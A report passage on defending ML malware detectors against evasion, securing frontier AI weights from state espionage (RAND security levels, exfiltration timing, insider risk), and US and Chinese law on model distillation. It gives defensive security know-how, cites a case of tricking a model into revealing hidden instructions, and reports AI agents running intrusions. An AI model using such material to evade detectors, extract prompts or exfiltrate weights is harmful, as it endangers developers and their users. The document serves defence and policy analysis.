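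MalSets has this kind of safeguard. If a password-stealing function contributes 3 and ten harmless functions contribute −0.4 each, a detector that adds them up gets −1 and lets the file through. MalSets keeps only the highest value on each of 200 internal scales, so nothing the attacker adds can lower the 3. A final layer without negative weights then turns those values into a score. None of the five attacks that Herzog and colleagues tried made MalSets miss an app it had previously detected.

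The safeguards stop harmless content from counting in a file's favour, which makes false alarms harder to avoid. They lowered MalSets' F1 by 20.2%, while monotone versions of DREBIN, LightGBM and DeepDrebin lost between 22.8% and 64.9%. The guarantee covers only additions, so an attacker can still succeed by hiding or rewriting the malicious part, or by slipping bad examples into the training data.

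Whether the safeguard's benefit outweighs its drawbacks depends on how much malware attackers alter. Without it, F1 fell from 48.1% to 36.7% when attackers altered all their malware, and to 30.3% when they also tried to keep their apps out of the sample that analysts label for retraining. If F1 falls roughly in proportion to the share of malware altered, MalSets scores higher only when attackers alter at least about 85% of it in the first case and 55% in the second. An organisation that expects spies to target it should still prefer the monotone model, because it cares most about detecting altered files.

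### Voting by parts and by models

Randomised smoothing classifies many versions of a file, each with random parts missing, and takes a majority vote. *RS-Del* (2023) creates these versions by deleting random bytes. A small edit survives in only some of the versions, so it can change only some of the votes. The developer can therefore calculate how many edits the verdict is certain to withstand.

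A variant in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cuts the file into chunks, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose 70 of 100 chunks look malicious and 30 look harmless. An attacker who rewrites 19 chunks can change the vote to 51–49 at most, so the detector still flags the file. Rewriting 20 could produce a tie.

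The guarantees cover only small edits. With random deletion, *RS-Del* reports a certified accuracy of 91% against edits of up to 128 bytes, but Nasr and colleagues found that most common file formats leave room for over 1,000 bytes of changes near the start of the file alone. Smoothing also requires many classifications per file, and stronger guarantees generally lower accuracy.

Combining several models into an ensemble, so that an attacker has to fool them all, has had discouraging results as a defence. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) combined three very different networks and found no gain in robustness, and sometimes a loss. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020) describes an ensemble for PDF files that helped against gradient attacks but not against large changes. Attackers can combine methods too, and *Adversarial Deep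 Ensemble* (2020) found that this made its attacks notably more effective.

One newer result looks better. *A Multi-task Mixture of Experts Framework for Malware Classification* (2026) describes a detector that combines specialised sub-networks, and reports an attack success rate of 6.58%, against about 14% for two similar designs. That rate is the share of altered malware the detector missed. In a separate test it also missed 3.3% of unaltered malware, so the attack itself may account for only about half of the misses.

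### Limiting feedback and watching behaviour

A vendor whose detector runs on its own servers can limit what unknown submitters learn by withholding scores, delaying verdicts, or answering only after several checks have finished. The delays also make honest users wait longer for a result. A cap on queries has to be very tight to matter, since McFadden and colleagues needed an average of only 7.4 queries per app, or 3.6 after practising on a similar detector. These measures don't restrict an attacker who owns a copy of the product.

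Behavioural detection is the most useful addition to a file scanner, because disguised malware usually still behaves the same way. Suppose an attack cuts the scanner's detection rate to 20%, and a behavioural monitor catches 90% of the rest. Together they catch 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 92%. But the malware may do some damage before the monitor stops it.

The calculation is wrong if one alteration can fool both layers. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* cites an attack that beat two models, one trained on files and the other on behaviour. Testers should therefore send the same altered files through the whole product and report how many get past every layer.

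### Signs that someone is probing

A detector that judges each file separately can't recognise a series of attempts. *MalProtect* (2023) describes "stateful" defences, which remember earlier submissions and look for patterns. The owner can watch for three:

| Sign | How to measure it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate submissions | Compare each file with recent ones from the same or linked accounts | A developer is testing successive builds |
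| Scores creeping towards the threshold | Plot the detector's internal scores for each group of similar files | An update removed a suspicious component |
| Alerts fall while incidents do not | Track the share of confirmed infections that the detector missed | Staff have become better at finding infections |

For the first sign, the owner needs a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the file changes slightly. Joyce and colleagues used one called TLSH to remove near-duplicates from their dataset, at a setting that wrongly matches 0.00181% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, comparing one new file with ten million stored ones would produce about 181 false matches. Comparing it only with recent files from linked accounts avoids most of these false matches.

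*Against All Odds* (2020) describes the winning defence in an evasion competition. That defence left out such a check because the rules capped false positives at 1%. A vendor can avoid adding false positives by using a match to delay a verdict or call in an analyst, rather than to block the file.

The owner can see the second sign even if the product never reveals its scores. If similar files score 0.97, 0.88, 0.74 and then 0.58 against a threshold of 0.5, the pattern is worth investigating before a fifth file arrives. Attackers can adapt to this check too. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) notes that modified versions of existing attacks bypass Blacklight, a leading stateful defence. An attacker who practises offline may also submit only the final version.

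Only the third sign can expose that attacker, because it depends on infections that staff find by other means. Suppose a company usually has 500 alerts a month and finds ten infections that the detector missed. If alerts drop to 300 and staff still find ten missed infections, the share of infections missed has risen from 2% to 3.2%, assuming every alert was correct. Ten cases are too few to prove an attack, but analysts can test whether small changes to the missed files push their scores back above the threshold.

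## Protecting the weights from state espionage

A foreign state that wants a language model can copy it by sending queries, as in the campaigns described earlier, or steal the weights. Stealing the weights is harder but gives the state the model itself. The better attack depends on what the state wants the model for.

### Why a state would want a model

A state's simplest motive for stealing weights is to catch up without paying for the training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 paper from the US research organisation RAND, cites a report that training GPT-4 cost $78 million. The paper puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, a thief could generate over 15 trillion tokens for what OpenAI reportedly spent on training.

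Stolen weights also offer a partial way around US export controls, which limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but a single copy can run on one or two servers. Serving millions of people would still take many chips. A state trying to make its own chips would gain more from stolen chip designs.

A third motive is to use a model without safeguards or monitoring. Anthropic could describe the work of GTG-20006, a Russian group, in detail and then cut it off because the group ran its agents on Claude. A group with its own copy of the weights would leave no such record with the developer, and it could retrain the model not to refuse. A distilled copy is just as private but less capable.

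A state may also want to find weaknesses in a rival's systems, and the most capable models can search software for flaws. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes private fear of a closed model that China cannot access. Neither article shows a plan to steal Mythos, but both show why someone might want to. Stolen weights also allow white-box attacks on applications built on the model, although a surrogate trained on the model's answers may be enough for those.

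The last motive is to get information from the model. A spy service that wants personal data could try to extract training data through the API. It might instead want secret discoveries. On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threaten current encryption. A thief with the right unreleased model might be able to reproduce them, but stealing the researchers' notes would be quicker.

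### Queries or the file

| | Copying by queries | Taking the file |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $9 million for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges at the prices assumed earlier, plus training | A break-in or a recruited insider, with no training |
| Completeness | Partial, and limited to what the copier asked about | Exact, including abilities that nobody thought to ask about |
| What else it takes | A capable starting model and chips for training | Chips to run the model, and its architecture |
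| Exposure | The provider can log every request | The theft may go unnoticed for years, but is plainly a crime |
| If the victim notices | The provider can close the accounts | The victim can't get the weights back |

Copying a model through queries is likely to be discovered, but so far the accused companies have suffered little beyond bad publicity and lost accounts. A state caught breaking into an AI developer would risk much more. A state trying to catch up in general is therefore better off using queries, unless it wants everything the model can do or wants to use it in secret. In those cases, stealing the weights is the better choice.

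RAND points out that states reuse their hacking tools, so one more break-in costs far less than the price of developing those tools would suggest.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Attackers have already used most of these methods against other targets.

| Category | Routes | Example |
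|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that nobody has updated |
| Stealing or abusing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor in a login product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distillation |
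| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up a machine's electromagnetic emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in an office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with code that the developer builds on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting a spy hired |

Some of these attacks are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably beyond criminals but feasible for states, so a company that has learned only from criminal attacks may have no defence against them.

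Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. If each of the nine categories gives an attacker an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that the attacker succeeds in at least one is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. If the developer spends its whole budget on halving the risk in one category, the overall chance falls only to 35%.

The five security levels describe how capable an attacker the developer can probably keep out. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

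| Level | Whom it should stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers; encryption; hardware login keys |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; approval by several people; monitoring of insiders; two independent layers of security |
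| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; limits on output built into hardware; confidential computing; no personal devices near the machines; vetting of investors; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production; supervised access for everyone; very few trusted suppliers; eight layers |

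The layers show how steep the scale is. If each layer stops 80% of attackers and the layers fail independently, 4% of attackers get through two layers, 0.16% get through four, and about one in 400,000 gets through eight. Real layers are rarely that independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, they protect the weights no better than a single layer would.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed estimates, and nobody has publicly shown that a system built to either level would stop the attackers it was designed for.

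### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not verify the report.

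Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable because an outsider can't easily see who can copy the weights or how many people must approve copying them. The true level could be higher or lower than RAND's assessment.

However, Anthropic had already conceded in an August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no leading developer could stop them. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so this admission makes a rating just below SL3 more plausible, depending on how sophisticated an insider Anthropic had in mind.

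Faisal reports that OpenAI did not answer. In November, the company had told the same newspaper that it took protecting its technology seriously "as a matter of national importance".

### What thieves are known to have taken

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The closest known events are leaks. RAND counts one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of such models, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. Neither is publicly known to have involved a foreign state.

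The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The best-documented case of AI espionage concerns chips and data centres. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described Google's AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that runs thousands of them as one supercomputer. The department does not mention weights. Ding was meanwhile founding an AI company in China and told investors that he could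 build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stood. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

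On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, almost $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing the conviction. In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

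The case proves that one employee could copy Google's secrets for almost a year, but not that China's government was behind the theft or gained from it. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

The link to a state is stronger for GTG-20006. Anthropic reports that the group stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. The group recovered the system's architecture, hardware parts list and suppliers, as well as details of a product the maker had not announced. It also copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components.

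Anthropic does not mention trained weights among the stolen material. But someone who knows how the drone's vision system works can build a better surrogate of it and use the surrogate to look for ways to hide from the drone. The group could also use the supplier list to choose its next targets. These are inferences, since nobody has reported how the group used what it learned.

### How long the file takes to leave

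A leading model is a very large file, which gives the defender an advantage that Google didn't have with Ding's documents. With N weights of b bytes each and a connection that carries r bytes per second, copying the file takes

t = N × b / r

A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte. An attacker with a connection of 1 gigabit per second could copy it out in about 2.2 hours. If the developer caps outgoing data at 1 gigabyte a day, the transfer takes 1,000 days, by which time the model will probably be out of date.

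A thief can shrink the file by storing each weight in half a byte, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. The last column of the table shows the thief's chance of taking the full file unnoticed if the developer's staff have a 1% chance of spotting the transfer each day.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full file | Half-size file | Chance of staying unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1 gigabit per second) | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | Over 99% |
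| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 5 days | 90% |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 50 days | 37% |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 500 days | 0.004% |

The experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some told RAND that caps were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it. Both views make sense, depending on where the cap is applied. A cap on the whole service would not prevent theft, because a service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends out about four terabytes, enough to hide four copies of the model.

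Suppose the same service runs on 1,000 servers. Each holds a copy of the model and sends out 4 gigabytes of answers a day, and the developer caps each at 5 gigabytes. A thief who controls one server can smuggle out 1 gigabyte a day, so stealing the model takes 1,000 days. A thief who controls all 1,000 can take a different thousandth of the file from each and finish in a day. The cap therefore has to be in hardware that an intruder can't reprogram from the server, and the developer has to add up unusual traffic across all the servers.

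Caps also slow research, because developers often move whole models between data centres. Each transfer needs an approved route, so a researcher who wants to try a model on a new cluster may have to wait for approval.

A network cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a memory card, which is one reason SL4 bans personal devices near the machines. It also doesn't protect smaller secrets: at a megabyte per page, Ding's 2,000 pages would have taken only two days to send out under the tightest cap in the table. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers such secrets, the techniques and know-how that make models better. It lists 44 ways to steal them and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. They may be more valuable than the current model's weights to a state that wants to train its own next model.

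### Keeping the weights from people who need them

Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder with control of the machine can then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap:

1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form.
2. The chip sends a signed statement of which program it is running.
3. A separate key server checks that program against an approved list, and releases the key only if it matches.
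4. The chip decrypts the weights in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a strategic next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. It doesn't protect the weights if the approved program leaks them, someone adds a malicious program to the approved list, or the chip has a flaw. It also slows debugging, because researchers can't freely inspect the memory of a malfunctioning program, and any change to that program needs approval before it can run.

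Limiting access to the weights reduces the number of people a spy could recruit or impersonate. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, the yearly chance of at least one compromise is 63% with 1,000 people and 5% with 50. Some of the experts insisted on limiting access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

A developer can avoid much of this conflict by letting more people use the weights without being able to copy them. For example, a researcher could submit a training job and get back only the results. This works less well for studying the model's inner workings, where researchers may need to examine the weights themselves. Approvals also take time. If a team runs 20 experiments a week and each waits half a day for approval, the waits add up to ten working days, though people can do other work in the meantime.

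Companies have also begun to treat their own staff as a possible way in for spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own employees, and it has told investors that people using false identities keep applying to work there. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building that houses its most advanced AI work.

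Checks at hiring would catch some of those applicants, but probably not someone like Ding, who joined Google in 2019 and began copying files three years later, when a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. Monitoring what employees copy would have had a better chance of catching him, but it also raises false alarms. If a company has 5,000 employees, five of them spies, and its monitoring flags 80% of spies and 1% of everyone else, it will flag four spies and about 50 innocent people. A company that handles those 50 badly will lose good researchers, and it will lose many more if it treats foreign-born staff as suspects.

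| Measure | Main cost to research | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound caps | Slower movement of models between sites | The company's own testers get a dummy file of the same size out |
| Confidential computing | Harder debugging; approval for each new program | The key server releases a key to an unapproved program |
| Narrow access | Waiting for approval; less direct study of the weights | More people or programs can read the weights than the access list shows |
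| Insider screening and monitoring | Slower hiring; less trust and openness | An audit finds large copies of confidential files that raised no alarm |

### When AI carries out the break-in

The levels date from 2024, when a complex intrusion required a team of skilled people. AI now does much of that work. In most of the hacking operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried out or directed the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one case, criminals collected over 2,100 sets of login credentials, covering more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

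Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed or how well a developer at SL3 would withstand one. Anthropic could stop these attackers from using Claude, but a state that had stolen a capable model could run it without safeguards and use it to steal the next one.

The speed of attackers is part of the problem. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals used AI to get from one stolen developer token (a digital key to a company's systems) to full control of the company's cloud in about three hours. If the victim had been an AI developer with no cap on outgoing data, copying a one-terabyte model would have taken another 2.2 hours, so the whole theft could have been completed in a single night.

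Low prices would also matter. If an AI-run attempt cost $200, many criminal groups could afford the $200,000 needed for 1,000 attempts. If such groups can buy skills that only states used to have, SL3 may no longer be enough even against them. Defenders should use the same models to look for flaws in their own networks, but they then have to repair every important flaw they find, while an attacker needs only one that they missed.

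AI helps an attacker less against physical limits. A more skilful intruder still can't push a terabyte through a connection that hardware restricts to 1 gigabyte a day, or reach a machine with no connection. Automated hacking therefore strengthens the case for the slow, inconvenient measures in SL4 and SL5.

### Can anyone reach SL5 in time?

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It considered existing products and standard practice inadequate to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary work could take years. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests five years of research and development, along with massive investment. Some sceptics doubt that anyone could protect a file in daily use from a leading state's top spies for even two years.

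One reply is that SL5 only requires security that can plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations, not all of them. Delaying theft is still valuable because models become outdated. If a state has a 90% chance of stealing a model in any given year, the theft takes 1.1 years on average. At 20%, it takes five years, by which time the model is several generations old.

Another reply is that even the most capable states can mount only a handful of top-priority operations, whereas they can run more than 100 standard operations a year. A state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal a model from a developer at SL4, and might never consider the model important enough.

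A developer can also protect some models more strictly than others. It can keep an unreleased model on an isolated network while staff test it, because the public doesn't need access yet. This isolation is harder to maintain when the developer wants to sell access. For that stage, RAND recommends developing sealed devices that run a model without revealing its weights, much like the sealed hardware that banks already use to protect their encryption keys.

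The strongest objection to all this is that a company that slows down to improve its security falls behind rivals that don't. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better security would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow the companies down (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks companies should have to do much more.

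The sceptics are probably right that no widely used commercial model will reach SL5 within the next year or two. Developers should still start working towards SL4 now by limiting access, capping their servers' output and testing their defences. Until they reach SL5, they should also assess, before training a model, what would happen if a state stole it. If the consequences would be unacceptable, they have to keep the model off the internet or delay training it until they can protect the weights.

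## What law and government policy offer the owner of a copied model

A model's owner can close a copier's accounts without going to court. To win damages or stop a rival from selling the copy, the owner needs a legal claim, and none of the usual claims fits copying a model by querying it very well. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have responded to such copying with bans, public accusations and appeals to the US government. None of their published reports on the copying campaigns mentions a lawsuit against a Chinese developer.

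### Claims over copied answers

Breach of contract is the most obvious claim. Toner (2026) told the Senate that all three companies considered the copying a breach of their terms of service, because the copiers were training competing models. But it is hard to find a defendant who agreed to those terms. The operator of a transfer station agreed to them under a false name, but the lab behind it may not have. SenseTime allegedly bought other people's saved conversations, which didn't require an account. The owner would also have to prove a loss, even though copiers paid for many of the answers.

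US copyright law may also stop an AI developer from enforcing its terms of use. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, partly because X was using its terms to control the copying of posts it didn't own. An AI developer that tries to control text nobody owns could face the same objection.

Trade secret law depends on how the copier got the secret. The federal statute treats misrepresentation as an improper means but allows reverse engineering. A copier can argue that querying a model is like buying a machine and working out how it was built, which is lawful. The owner can reply that a copier who used false names and stolen API keys, unlike an honest buyer, got access by improper means.

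Identifying the secret that the copier took is harder, since the provider sells answers to anyone who pays. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs count as trade secrets. The closest precedent, *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), helps owners. A rival had used a program to collect over 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. The appeals court held that taking enough quotes could amount to stealing the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Hidden reasoning is a stronger candidate for trade secret protection than ordinary answers, because the provider shows it to nobody. The medical AI company OpenEvidence relied on a similar theory in February 2025, when it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, for allegedly tricking OpenEvidence's model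 into revealing its hidden instructions.

Copyright is the weakest claim. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author, so an answer written entirely by a model has no copyright to infringe. A developer did lose a copyright case in 2025 for training a competing product on a rival's text: a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal rulings. But people had written those summaries. (Ross appealed.)

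The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids access to a computer without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with valid access doesn't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A registered customer who ignores a no-training clause is therefore probably safe from the law, but a copier who uses stolen keys or returns under a new name after a ban is not. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that a company broke the law when it kept accessing Facebook after a written warning and switched network addresses to get around a block. An owner who bans a copier should therefore tell it in writing that its permission has ended. According to Just Security, this law may fit the campaigns more directly than trade secret law does.

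Fraud is easy to prove when copiers use stolen payment cards, though the cardholders are victims as much as the developer is. The case is less clear when copiers pay for accounts themselves under false names. The Supreme Court ruled in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a lie which induces a deal can be fraud even if the victim loses no money. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers are property.

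Even a strong legal claim may achieve little against a defendant in China. Just Security notes that criminal indictments would be difficult to enforce there. A civil judgment is also difficult to enforce unless the defendant has assets abroad. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, has more to lose from a civil judgment than a private company such as DeepSeek.

### Claims over stolen weights

Most of these difficulties don't arise when someone steals the weights. The owner of a closed model never gives the weights file to ordinary customers, so a thief can't claim to have bought or reverse-engineered it. Breaking in to copy the file is unauthorized access, and an investigator who finds the thief's copy can compare it with the original number by number. In the Ding case, which concerned secret documents, the trade secret convictions were the ones that stood.

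The owner has to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the file secret. A defence lawyer could cite the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic fall at or just below RAND's SL3 to argue that their measures were inadequate, although the law doesn't require security that can stop a state.

### What Washington has done so far

No US measure has yet penalized a company for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported on 15 October that the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over it. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on that list. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Washington to list Chinese developers for distillation and to pass the House bill in the table.

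| Measure | What it does | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Promises companies information and help, and a search for penalties | In effect since 23 April |
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | Orders security agencies to work with willing AI companies | Issued in June |
| House bill, H.R. 8283 | Creates a public list of copiers and allows sanctions | Approved in committee on 22 April; not law by mid-November |
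| Senate bill, S. 5252 (BLADE Act) | Creates a similar list and requires sanctions | Introduced on 5 August |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | Recommends detection, altered answers and shared records | Published in September; voluntary |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Orders voluntary standards against distillation | Announced on 22 October |

Michael Kratsios accused China of industrial-scale copying in the memo NSTM-4. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists the memo's four commitments: the government will tell AI companies who is copying their models and how, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. Only the last could hurt a copier, and it commits the government only to exploring options. The government may have been cautious for diplomatic reasons,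 since The Next Web noted that a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi was due three weeks later.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the military, the energy department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with AI companies, a period that ended by late October. It mentions malicious distillation, but much of the help on offer, such as vetting staff and securing data centres, would do more against theft of the weights than against distillation.

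The September advisory went further than either memorandum in telling companies what to do. But the NSA, CISA and FBI only recommend these steps, and the advisory gives no legal protection to a company that secretly worsens an honest customer's answers.

### The two sanctions bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) came first, in April. The committee vote was 43–0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million by 2031.

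Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, followed in August with a U.S. Senate bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, whose chairman is a co-sponsor. Both bills would give officials 180 days to identify the copiers and the networks that sell them accounts.

The bills differ in whether penalties are mandatory. In the House bill, officials vote on whether to put a copier on the Entity List, and the president may freeze its US property. The Senate bill requires both steps unless the president certifies that a waiver is in the national interest. Its sponsors describe it as authorizing sanctions (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026), but its text uses the mandatory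 "shall". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) favors the House approach because a president who can choose when to impose sanctions can offer to withhold them if a lab stops copying. The Senate bill's waiver would preserve some of that bargaining power.

The Senate bill would let officials infer copying from the volume and coordination of requests, their focus on particular abilities, or how well they match the development schedule of another model. This is realistic, since copiers rarely state their purpose. It also means the government could sanction a company on evidence that outsiders can't check, because the public list can't include an owner's confidential information without the owner's permission. The bill would give the owner no compensation and no new right to sue.

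### Export controls

The US government could put the accused companies on the Entity List without a new law. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is acting against US security or foreign policy interests. Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List, then barring American cloud companies from training the copiers' models, and freezing the copiers' property only if they continue copying.

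Listing has a discouraging record so far. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 and SenseTime since 2019, for other reasons, yet Anthropic accused both of copying Claude. Listing limits what a company can buy from American suppliers, but a transfer station can still sell it a model's answers. Listed companies have also set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. A rule that would automatically cover subsidiaries was suspended until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

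Export controls on model weights would not stop the copying campaigns, because the copiers receive only text. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. The government can also restrict access to a particular model, but this is a blunt tool, as the worldwide shutdown of Fable and Mythos in June showed.

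*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the US think tank IAPS, argues that NSTM-4 needs a companion policy on chips because copying and access to advanced chips are linked. Such a policy would target the chips, which copiers can't get from a transfer station.

### China's threats and its own law

China can carry out the countermeasures its commerce ministry has threatened. American AI developers sell little in China, so Just Security expects Beijing would use minerals as leverage instead. The United States can separate almost no heavy rare earths, which many industries need. China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions also lets a Chinese company sue anyone who helps enforce them, which would put American cloud companies with Chinese business in a difficult position.

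State media have focused on American motives. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly the head of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying the accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leaders. SenseTime appeared on Anthropic's list three months later.

China's own rules are stricter than this suggests. Its 2023 regulations on generative AI require providers to use training data from lawful sources and to respect trade secrets. Since October 2025, its unfair competition law has also banned companies from obtaining a competitor's data by fraud or by bypassing technical protections. In 2025, a Beijing court found that the company behind the photo app B612 had competed unfairly by using the structure and parameters of a model belonging to Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app.

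An American owner could in theory rely on the same law, but it would have to hand its logs to a Chinese court and show harm in the Chinese market, where Anthropic, for example, refuses to sell. The better hope is that Chinese regulators will act for their own reasons, as the officials in Chengdu suggested they might.

### What the law requires of owners

European and Californian law also puts duties on the owner. Of the major laws, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the attacks described in this report. It requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist outsiders who try to change their outputs. Where appropriate, their makers must guard against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. These requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission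 proposed delaying them for many systems until as late as December 2027.

This duty does not cover many of the systems that attackers most want to fool. The Act's high-risk list excludes fraud detection and checks that only confirm a person's identity, and its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. So a company that sells a malware detector probably has no duty under Article 15 to test it against evasion, and customers who want those tests have to ask for them.

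For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its preamble mentions model theft but does not specifically address copying through queries. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

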